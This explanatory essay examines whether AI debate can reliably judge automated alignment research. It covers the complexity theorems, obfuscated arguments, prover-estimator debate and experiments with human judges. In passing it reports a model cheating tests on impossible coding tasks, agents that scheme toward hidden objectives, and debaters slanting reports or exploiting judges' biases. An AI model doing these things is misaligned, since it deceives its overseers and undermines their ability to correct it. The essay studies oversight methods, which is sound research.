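# What AI debate can still guarantee when it is used to judge alignment research

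## Debate as a proof system, and why research claims do not fit it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a claim before a weaker judge, either a human or a model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and developers usually train both systems on who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and justified it by an analogy with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions powerful parties it has no reason to trust and still reaches the right answer. The proof-system reading of debate is the view that debate, played optimally, works the same way and so yields correct verdicts.

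Treating debate as a proof system suits questions that resemble mathematics, but most questions in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, are of a different kind. A leading plan for the field is to hand more and more of this research to AI systems.

### Why automated alignment research needs an evaluator

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan would work. One generation of AI agents works with human researchers to produce a safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, and they help to assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on later experiments to expose bad papers, as most fields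 do, because an overconfident assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone caught the error.

Somebody therefore has to judge what the agents produce, and people judge much of it poorly. Experts can verify success on crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one, have no clear evaluation criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from human approval will still make mistakes on fuzzy tasks, and even without scheming, the mistakes that survive training will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite several examples, including Claude Opus 4.7, which by default tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when testers set it impossible coding tasks.

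Debate is one candidate for the evaluator. A developer could use it during training, to reward an agent for research that withstands criticism, or afterwards, to vet a finished report.

As a recurring example, suppose a research agent reports that a new unlearning method has removed a dangerous ability from a model, such as giving useful help with making a biological weapon. Unlearning is training that aims to delete one piece of knowledge or skill and leave the rest alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) includes an unlearning problem among its sample tasks for a research agent, which are estimated to need 5 to 15 days of human work. The agent's evidence is that the model's scores on relevant test questions have fallen to chance, that attempts to restore the ability by further training failed, and that an examination of the model's internals found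 no trace of it. One debater, Alice, defends the claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. The judge is a competent safety researcher who has an afternoon to evaluate the debate.

### The 2018 protocol

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
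4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater gave the most useful true information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater's training pushes it to maximise its own chance of winning.

The rules do not assign either debater the false side, so a debater that expects to lose by defending a falsehood can give the true answer instead. The hope is that at equilibrium, the state of training in which neither debater could gain by changing its policy, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. All of this depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical matter.

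"AI Safety via Debate" uses Go to show how a weak judge could evaluate an answer it cannot check directly. If a very strong Go program picks the best move in some position, a novice cannot tell whether the choice is good. But a second copy of the program can reply with a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when the novice can count the score. Why the first move was right depends on the whole tree of games that might have followed, which is far too large to show to anyone. A single game between strong players follows only one path through that tree, but it is evidence about the rest because each player could have taken a better branch at any turn if there was one.

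In the same way, a debate is meant to follow one path through a tree of arguments. Bob might object that every test question was multiple-choice. Alice replies that the agent also collected and graded free-text answers. Bob says that the graders counted refusals as ignorance. The judge can now settle the dispute by reading a few dozen transcripts. Neither debater has listed everything relevant to the unlearning method, and a debater that abandons its line of argument for a new one concedes under the rules. Debates can therefore be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

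### What the theorem states

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, and is usually considered feasible, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and asked which questions the game could then answer.

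Working alone, the judge *H* can answer the questions in the class P, which are easy to solve. If a single AI may propose a solution *x* and *H* only has to check it, they can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins when there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge still sides with her, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate under optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it runs. One example is finding perfect play in a game of limited length.

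Suppose, for example, the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after 100 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and check whether that number is prime.

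*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes cross-examination, in which a debater may question a saved copy of its opponent. The copy has no information about which branch the debate has since taken, so it cannot adjust an early statement to suit a later need. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that this addition extends the earlier result from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that can be checked in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, far too long for anyone to read.

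The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that, for the problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits a judge needs to inspect grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. In their construction, Alice writes out the value of every logical gate in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one gate he says is wrong. With about a million gates, the address takes 20 bits, and the judge reads three more to check that gate. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power.

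Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. What they took from the theorem was that the limit on such training might be the strength of the models rather than the weakness of the judge. Whether that carries over to research claims depends on what the theorem takes for granted:

1. The question has a defined answer.
2. The argument for that answer breaks down into steps that the judge can check.
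3. The judge is reliable at the last step, where the debate ends.
4. If an argument contains a flaw, the opposing debater can find it.

All four hold for counting primes.

### Testing the assumptions on the unlearning claim

The number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ is the same no matter who asks. Theorists also assume a fixed answer when they model human preferences. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for instance, describes the usual starting point as a fixed function that encodes what people truly want and that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. But no such function determines whether a research claim such as "The method has removed the ability" is true until somebody decides what "removed" means. It could mean that the model fails a given set of questions, that a week of further training does not restore the ability, or that nobody could restore it by any means.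 A method could meet one of these definitions and fail another.

The parties can agree on what a claim means before they start. Debate then has a well-defined question, but it is narrower than the developer's question of whether the model is safe to release. Inferring what matters from what was measured is the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues class as fuzzy. Barnes and Christiano had debaters argue over which of two answers is better rather than which is true. This handles sentences without a precise meaning, but the outcome then depends on the judge's own standard of "better".

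A word's meaning can also shift during an argument. "Ability" may mean accuracy on a test in one subclaim and usefulness to a trained biologist with a laboratory in the next. Each subclaim is true in its own sense, but together they appear to prove something that neither supports. Cross-examination helps because Bob can ask the saved copy of Alice which sense she meant and quote the reply. It works best when a precise sense exists and Alice is avoiding it. If the field has no settled definition of a model's ability, Alice can answer every question consistently and in good faith, and the judge must still decide whether her sense is the right one.

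The requirement that steps be checkable fails more gradually. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle that answers any single question with yes or no. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Most of the review is routine procedure, with calls to the oracle for questions such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. Much of the unlearning report would fit this form. Any computation an AI performs can in principle be rewritten as steps that a person could judge, with at most a polynomial slowdown, but even that can be impractical. If the rewriting squares the length, a million steps become a trillion.

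Research taste is especially hard to defend in a debate. An experienced researcher may look at the unlearning results and suspect that the training has taught the model to withhold the knowledge, because similar methods have disappointed before and the curves look wrong. That suspicion may deserve weight. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI that has absorbed thousands of experiments would have this problem with its judge to an even greater degree. If Bob's best reason is a suspicion of this kind, he can't give the judge evidence to check.

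A related difficulty arises when a judgement depends on many pieces of evidence together. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a debate explores one line of evidence, while many judgements combine several. Their remedy was to let one debater summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary, which works when the parts combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Suppose that the unlearning report rests on ten evaluations, all of which assume that a model with the knowledge will show it when asked. If that assumption is false, all ten fail together. A debate that examines one of them may show that it was done competently and that its stated result is correct. The error is treating the ten as independent, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to handle such correlated uncertainty.

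The remaining question is whether the judge is reliable. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could not misreport a pixel. Debates about fuzzy research usually end on questions that are harder to check, such as whether a result from a small model is good evidence about a large one, and the judge's errors on those questions may lean in one direction.

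A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so it does not average out. If eleven judges vote and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 30%, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority is right about 8% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. In the unlearning case, the misconception might be that a model which cannot answer a question does not contain the answer. Debaters trained to win would have a strong incentive to exploit it. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic, and suggest that debate works above some threshold of judging ability. They left open whether people are above it. There is reason to doubt that they are for fuzzy tasks, which are hard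 to supervise partly because human judgement is flawed.

A debate can mislead a judge about other matters even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments may win, so a debater can choose among them for other reasons. In their mathematical model of a debate, a debater can slant its reports slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and the information it passes to the judge on an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice could win fairly on the unlearning method and still leave the judge with a more favorable view of the whole model than the evidence supports.

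### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption that debaters can find every flaw is the most serious problem for treating debate as a proof system, because it fails even when the question is precise and the judge is perfect. Barnes and Christiano studied debates between people on physics problems and found that the dishonest side could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with feasible effort. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is at fault.

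RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number known to be composite but far too hard to factor, gives a simple example. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because it has none smaller than some number *X* and none larger. At least one of those subclaims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The argument trees they built for their physics problems looked much more like honest arguments.

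They also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of the two is false. Splitting each of them the same way gives four subclaims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, still with only one false, and the debater need not know which one.

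If an argument has 1,000 subclaims and Bob can't tell which one is flawed, he can do no better than pick one at random for the judge to check. He therefore exposes the flaw in one debate out of 1,000, on average. In the other 999, the judge sees Bob attack a true subclaim for no good reason. Repeating the debate helps little, because it takes 693 debates for the chance of catching the flaw to pass one half, and the judge could check all 1,000 subclaims with not much more effort.

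The judge also cannot reject every long argument that nobody has managed to verify, because honest arguments are often long and unverified too. A true conclusion that rests on 1,000 true subclaims looks almost the same to the judge as an argument with a hidden flaw. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and whatever the judge checks holds up. In some of the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence in a single subclaim to favour the right side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

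The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. As Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the PSPACE result needs Bob to work out directly which of Alice's subclaims is false. He can do this with unlimited computing power, but for a real debater the search may be far harder than building the argument was. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, the trustworthy conclusions shrink from NEXP to the class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a checker with access to random numbers to verify.

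Better debate rules do not remove the need for many human answers either, so long as the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many questions such a protocol needs. If a claim holds only when 1,000 separate subclaims all hold, a checker must ask the human oracle at least 900 questions to be right 95% of the time, even with an honest debater helping. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments only where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims leave the overall verdict unchanged, and a chain of 1,000 necessary subclaims falls far short of that condition.

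The unlearning claim, read strictly, has this form. The ability is gone only if no prompt, further training or combination of tools can bring it back, so a single successful attack refutes the claim. Suppose Alice lists 1,000 families of attack and asserts that each one fails. Bob may have good general reasons to doubt her, such as the model relearning neighbouring material suspiciously fast, but still not know which attack would work. Alice need not be trying to deceive anyone, since a large, well-meant research project with one bad experiment would look the same.

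### Uses that do not need the proof-system reading

Debate also has weaker uses that do not require a correct verdict on every question. It can locate the crux of a disagreement, meaning a subclaim that would change a party's view of the main claim if it were settled, and so show researchers which experiment to run. It can discourage false claims, since a system loses reward whenever its opponent finds the fault in one. Combined with continued training on a system's own recent outputs, it might keep the error rate low in settings where a few bad decisions cannot do much harm. Debate also gives training a definite score, which developers may be able to use to check whether a model has held back strategies that would have scored higher.

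## Guarantees that hold only under extra conditions

Theorists have kept looking for a version of the 2018 theorem that holds when debaters have limited computing power. They want a proof because it would cover every strategy open to a debater, including ones no tester has thought of, while experiments sample only the arguments today's models happen to make. The UK AI Security Institute argues in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, that high-assurance alignment will require formal guarantees as well as experiments.

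The main result in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is one such guarantee. If people could judge an AI's computation correctly by answering enough questions about it, a suitable debate reaches the same verdict with a constant number of answers, however long the computation. The honest debater's workload also stays bounded, even against an opponent with far more computing power. However, the debater making the argument must write out all of it in steps that a person could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) compare this to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any criticism. They designed prover-estimator debate to try to keep the guarantee without requiring the debater to write out every step.

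### How prover-estimator debate works

In the older recursive protocols, Bob had to choose which of Alice's subclaims to attack, which is what obfuscated arguments exploit. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely the subclaims are, and Alice has to find a mistake in his numbers. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. The steps are:

1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is.
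2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims, whose answers combine by a rule that everyone knows.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
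5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob's probability for it was off in the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the final comparison with the judge counts most.

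Suppose that the unlearning claim holds if at least two of three checks hold, that all three do hold, and that the judge can settle any of them. With a growth factor of 1.5, the opening payment is at most 0.44, the payment for comparing the claim with its subclaims is at most 0.67, and the payment for the judge's answer is at most 1. If Bob truthfully gives a probability of 1 throughout, Alice collects 0.44. If he starts at 0.3 and then admits that all three checks hold, she collects an average of 0.13 at the start and 0.47 for predicting the jump, or 0.60 in total. Bob can hide the jump by giving each check a 53% chance of holding and claiming that if any check fails, exactly two do. But then the judge confirms whichever check Alice picks, and she collects the 0.47 at that step instead. Either way, Bob loses 0.16 more than if he had told the truth.

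Suppose that the unlearning claim is false because one of ten necessary subclaims is false, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess the false subclaim and would have lost nine debates out of ten.

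Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that both examples generalise. If an honest Alice can answer all her own subclaims and her argument meets a further condition called stability, she earns at least a fixed amount against any Bob, however powerful. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can produce probabilities that, on average over the questions, she cannot tell from the truth. So when Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response, her best strategy gives the right answer to a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions, where ε is an error level chosen in advance.

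An honest Alice needs to do no more work than answering the subclaims she raises. The bound on Bob's work grows as *q*·2³ᑫ·*n*·*d*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims per step, *n* the length of the question, *d* the number of levels, and η the extra reward that a dishonest Alice might still collect. Each unit of this work may include consulting Alice's strategy. With two subclaims per step, 2³ᑫ is 64, but with ten it is about a billion, so each step can have only a few subclaims. η must also be tiny. With five levels, a growth factor of 4 and ε at 0.05, 1/η² is about 6.7 billion. Real debaters might need far less work than this upper bound, but "comparable" computing power in the theorem can still mean a very large multiple.

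The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it does not give a way to build him, because the procedure that constructs his probabilities requires the true answers at every step. Nor does it address whether training would find him.

### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε can change the probability of the verdict by at most ρε, even when the changes are coordinated. If small errors in the subclaims could flip the verdict, Bob could lie about the main claim and hide the lie by misstating each subclaim's probability by too little for Alice to gain from exposing any one of them. The same ρ also sets how fast the stakes grow.

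A claim that needs 20 independent subclaims has a probability of 0.82 if each is 0.99 likely, and 0.36 if each is 0.95 likely. That difference changes the verdict from probably true to probably false, yet few people could say whether they are 99% or 95% sure that a result from a small model carries over to a large one. For this argument, where ρ is 20, the claim can be even less likely if the subclaims are not independent. If Bob has a 5% doubt about each subclaim and his doubts never overlap, they add up to 100%, and the claim is certainly false.

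Arguments from redundant evidence do much better. If a claim needs the support of most of 30 studies and 20 support it, at least five of the 20 would have to be wrong to overturn it. To be sure of a reversal, Bob would need to doubt the 20 studies by an average of 25% each, so ρ is 4. An argument that a release is safe does better still if it needs only one of three safeguards to work. If all three work, a 5% doubt about each can cast at most 5% doubt on the conclusion, so ρ is 1.

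The 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the others. This error made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for fuzzy judgements, since an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise subclaims deserves suspicion anyway. They hope that questions will divide neatly into two kinds. Software that checks formal proofs could handle mathematical subclaims, which do depend on every step, and debate could handle empirical claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

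Only some alignment claims are stable. "The model's average score on these tests fell to near chance" is one, because a few badly graded answers would barely change the average. But a safety assessment usually requires claims like "No attack can restore the ability", which are unstable because a single counterexample refutes them. A developer can sometimes replace such a claim with a more stable one, for example by adding safeguards that would each be enough on their own, though the new claim may be weaker than the one the developer wanted.

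Evidence that looks redundant may also have a single point of failure. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its basic claims have enough independent evidence. The paper's proof uses John von Neumann's majority-vote method for correcting errors and applies to the stability condition in use at the time. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and the paper leaves open whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell. For example, the ten unlearning evaluations share one assumption. As a majority vote with all ten in favour, the argument has a ρ of only 2, yet the conclusion can be false even if all ten are competent. Stability limits the effect of errors in the subclaims, but the error here is in the rule for combining them.

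### What happens to unstable questions

Bob wins against a dishonest Alice whether or not her argument is stable, but he can also defeat an honest Alice if her only argument for a true claim is unstable. He does this by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. A rejection therefore means that Alice has not supported the claim with a stable argument, and the claim may still be true.

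Abstaining on unstable claims is useful to someone judging alignment research when wrongly accepting a claim is much worse than waiting. A developer that gets no verdict on the strict unlearning claim can keep the model restricted or ask for different evidence. The rule also rewards agents for producing redundant evidence. In software, Alice would have to supply enough tests that her code probably works, even though no single test proves much. But if most of the important claims are unstable, abstention is of little use, because the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and would fall back on the lone judge that debate was supposed to improve on.

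The theorem also doesn't guarantee that debate can separate questions that have stable arguments from those that don't. It guarantees that Alice answers correctly at equilibrium only if at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions lack stable arguments. With the figures used above for Bob's workload, that is about one question in 82,000. A developer could at least notice when the conditions fail, because Alice's average payoff then falls below a threshold known in advance.

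Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The technical work impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions down. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, because anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples that she and Christiano had originally given, and she found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a bit misleading.

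Irving agreed with Barnes, and the post includes a similar concession that the protocol offers one route to stability but does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, pushed back by asking whether Barnes already knew that obfuscation need only make the protocol miss some true answers, since people who hadn't known this should find the result significant. Both points hold. The theorem makes rejection safer than it was, with the known drawback of missing some true answers, but leaves the number of acceptable claims about where Barnes thought it was.

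Barnes saw two ways for that number to grow. Obfuscation might turn out to be rare, either because such arguments are hard to build or because debaters who know something can usually find a short, stable argument for it. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be if there were one. Mathematicians can often do this with a long proof, because they can use general concepts to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right.

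Pfau suggested a test of whether stable arguments exist for research judgements. The debaters see a textbook proof that is hidden from the judge and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that judgement, or for the suspicion that an unlearning method has only taught a model to withhold knowledge.

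### Later theorems

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of questions. It makes objecting to an unstable argument an explicit move. Alice breaks the claim down and states whether each subclaim is true. Bob then either shows that her argument is unstable, meaning too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the outcome. They repeat this until the judge checks a single subclaim. The result shows whether Alice lost because a subclaim was false or because her argument was unstable.

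Bob can choose subclaims at random, without knowing which are false or estimating how likely each is to be false. If Alice falsely claims that 20 of 30 studies support her, at least five of the 20 do not, so a random choice finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the chance of finding a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, Bob catches her over *d* levels with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, and 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If Alice offered 99 subclaims at each of the three levels, an exhaustive check would need 970,299 answers from the judge.

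The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's in complicated ways. Second, the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, which matters for a safety assessment because the developer needs the right answer about one particular model. The protocol still assumes that there is an agreed rule for combining subclaims and that the judge's answers are correct.

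Li and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows with ρᵈ, so no protocol that can only ask people questions does fundamentally better. With 20 necessary subclaims at each of three levels, the bound is on the order of 8,000 answers, one for every subclaim at the bottom of the tree. This makes Barnes's second hope more specific, because a protocol that accepts more honest arguments would have to use something besides the judge's answers. One possibility that Li and colleagues raise is Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

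That lower bound does not conflict with the very small number of queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed in *Debate is efficient with your time*, because Bob has unlimited computing power there and can point to the faulty step. Their proof also requires Alice to write out the judge's reasoning step by step, which she can do only if everyone knows exactly how the judge decides. They showed that letting the judge choose queries at random does not help in the cases of interest. They left open what happens with limited debaters, opaque judges or questions of human value. Debates about alignment research would involve limited debaters and an opaque judge, and often human values.

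Opacity also explains why debate uses two AIs. In theory, a single untrusted AI can convince a limited checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE. But the proof turns the question into polynomials, and the checker must ask for their values at points that correspond to no real question. A computer program can handle this translation, while a person who can say whether a study is flawed cannot answer the translated version. In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult a black box that nobody can look inside. The basic debate theorem relativises, unlike the single-AI result. Relativising is only a minimum requirement, because a black box for human judgement does not limit what the AIs can work out and so does not rule out obfuscated arguments.

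*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI, but needs one of two extra assumptions. Either the conclusion must stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, or human judgement must have a simple algebraic form. Li and colleagues point out that the first assumption is a special case of their own limit on sensitivity, so stability is still needed without a second debater. They also think it implausible that the inner workings of human judgement could be exposed in the way the algebraic methods need.

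None of these theorems controls what else the judge learns from a debate, the problem Holland and colleagues raised. Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge the average bias in Alice's reports over many rounds, even if each report is accurate enough to pass on its own. In their model, an unbiased Alice then wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, and an Alice with a large enough bias wins less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge more work and covers only the strategy they analysed.

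### What the debaters and the judge must know

Prover-estimator debate also requires that Alice be able to correctly answer every subclaim that could come up. Irving explained in the comments that stability would otherwise be too easy to get, because almost any question can be rewritten in an algebraic form with plenty of redundant evidence, even though Alice would have no idea how to answer the rewritten parts. A research agent can meet this condition for subclaims about its own work, such as which tests it ran and how it graded them, but not for many others. Nobody knows whether an untried attack would restore the ability until somebody tries it, and an agent may be only 70% confident that a small model predicts a large one.

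Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the theory assumes the two are similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the material she worked from. This may be the easiest condition to meet, since a developer can run a second copy of the research agent and give it the complete logs. The condition fails if the developer chose a weaker model for Bob because it seemed more trustworthy.

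The judge's errors are harder to deal with. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, noted that Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, and asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable. Irving answered that a debate is a shortcut for having people evaluate every branch of an argument, and that a systematic bias can make even the full evaluation wrong. He was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Stability gives some protection against scattered mistakes. A majority of 20 studies out of 30 is still a majority if the judge wrongly accepted four of them. But stability doesn't protect against a misconception that affects the judge's view of all 30.

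## Using debate to find the point on which a disagreement turns

Theorems about debate concern the judge's verdict. Even if a developer assumes that the verdict on the unlearning claim proves nothing, the transcript may show that Alice and Bob agree about almost everything in the agent's report and differ over one assumption. Knowing this would help a judge who has only an afternoon.

A debate can produce both a verdict on who won and a crux, the subclaim that would change a party's view if somebody settled it. If the judge reasons badly, the verdict will be bad, but the crux may still be useful because somebody can settle it by other means.

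The judge's view is the one that matters here. The debaters may be arguing for sides the developer assigned to them, and they need not believe what they argue.

### A crux that an experiment can settle

Bob says that the model still has the dangerous knowledge and has only learned to withhold it. Alice answers that the agent tried to restore the ability by further training and failed. Bob reads the logs and finds that those attempts used general biology textbooks and never the dangerous material. Alice objects that training on the dangerous material would teach the model the ability afresh, so its return would not show that the model had kept the knowledge. Bob then suggests fine-tuning the model (training it briefly) on half of the dangerous facts and testing it on the other half. If the model has lost the facts, learning some of them should not bring back the rest. Alice accepts the test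 and predicts that the model will still score at chance on the other half.

The claim "the ability is gone" has now become "it does not return after brief fine-tuning", which a day of computing can settle. How much the result matters depends on what the judge expects. Suppose the judge starts 60% sure that the ability is gone, and thinks the scores would stay at chance 95% of the time if it is gone and 20% of the time if the model is hiding it. Scores at chance should then raise the judge's confidence to 88%, and a recovery should lower it to 9%. An argument over whether the graders misread a few refusals might move the judge by only two or three points either way, so it is not a crux, even if the debaters argue hard over it.

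The judge only had to decide whether the experiment bears on the claim, not which debater was more honest. The new claim is weaker than the strict claim that no attack could ever restore the ability, but the judge can see exactly how much weaker it is.

### A crux that is itself a judgement

Suppose the scores do stay at chance. Bob accepts the result but argues that an hour of fine-tuning is nothing like what a well-funded group would do with a stolen copy of the model. Alice replies that the developer will offer the model only through its own servers, where customers can do very little fine-tuning. They now agree about every measurement but disagree about whether the test represents deployment, and no experiment the judge could order will settle that.

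The judge has still learned that the release depends on an assumption about who gets access to the model. The developer can therefore make tight security a condition of release, or have a security specialist check the assumption without needing to read the unlearning report. The judge can also report lower confidence and explain why.

But the debate has not made anyone better at answering the question. If safety researchers tend to overrate the kinds of test they know how to run, the judge will probably have the same bias after the debate as before it. The systematic error is now in one sentence instead of spread over a long report, which makes it easier to discuss, but hearing both sides may also make the judge more confident in a biased answer.

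One response is to let the judge decline to answer. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a form of debate in which a judge who thinks one side argued much better can still report 50-50 because that side never made a complete case. Bowman was content for many debates to end unresolved as long as the resolved ones were right. He thought human reasoning was fallible, so he wanted both a high standard of proof and an opponent who criticises every claim. He also worried about blind spots, which are topics or types of argument on which people keep making the same mistake even after repeated correction.

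### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Researchers have mostly measured whether debate helps judges pick the right answer, which is only indirect evidence about whether it finds cruxes. They usually compare debate with a judge working alone or with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is a harsh comparison but a relevant one because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person using AI today is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

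In the first experiments, in 2022, human debaters argued for one or two turns about a long story that the judge had not read. These debates did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result from longer debates on the same kind of question. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified, and the judge could comment after each round. Judges chose the correct answer from two options in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultations with a human adviser.

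Those debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 1,000 characters, but the judges' accuracy was within nine points of the best that Michael and colleagues thought possible on these questions. This is fairly good evidence that two informed opponents can show a judge where to look. When GPT-4 played the debaters, judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancy, so debate no longer had an advantage. Judges also rated GPT-4 much worse than people at engaging with the opponent's arguments, and debaters who don't address each other's arguments are unlikely to find a crux.

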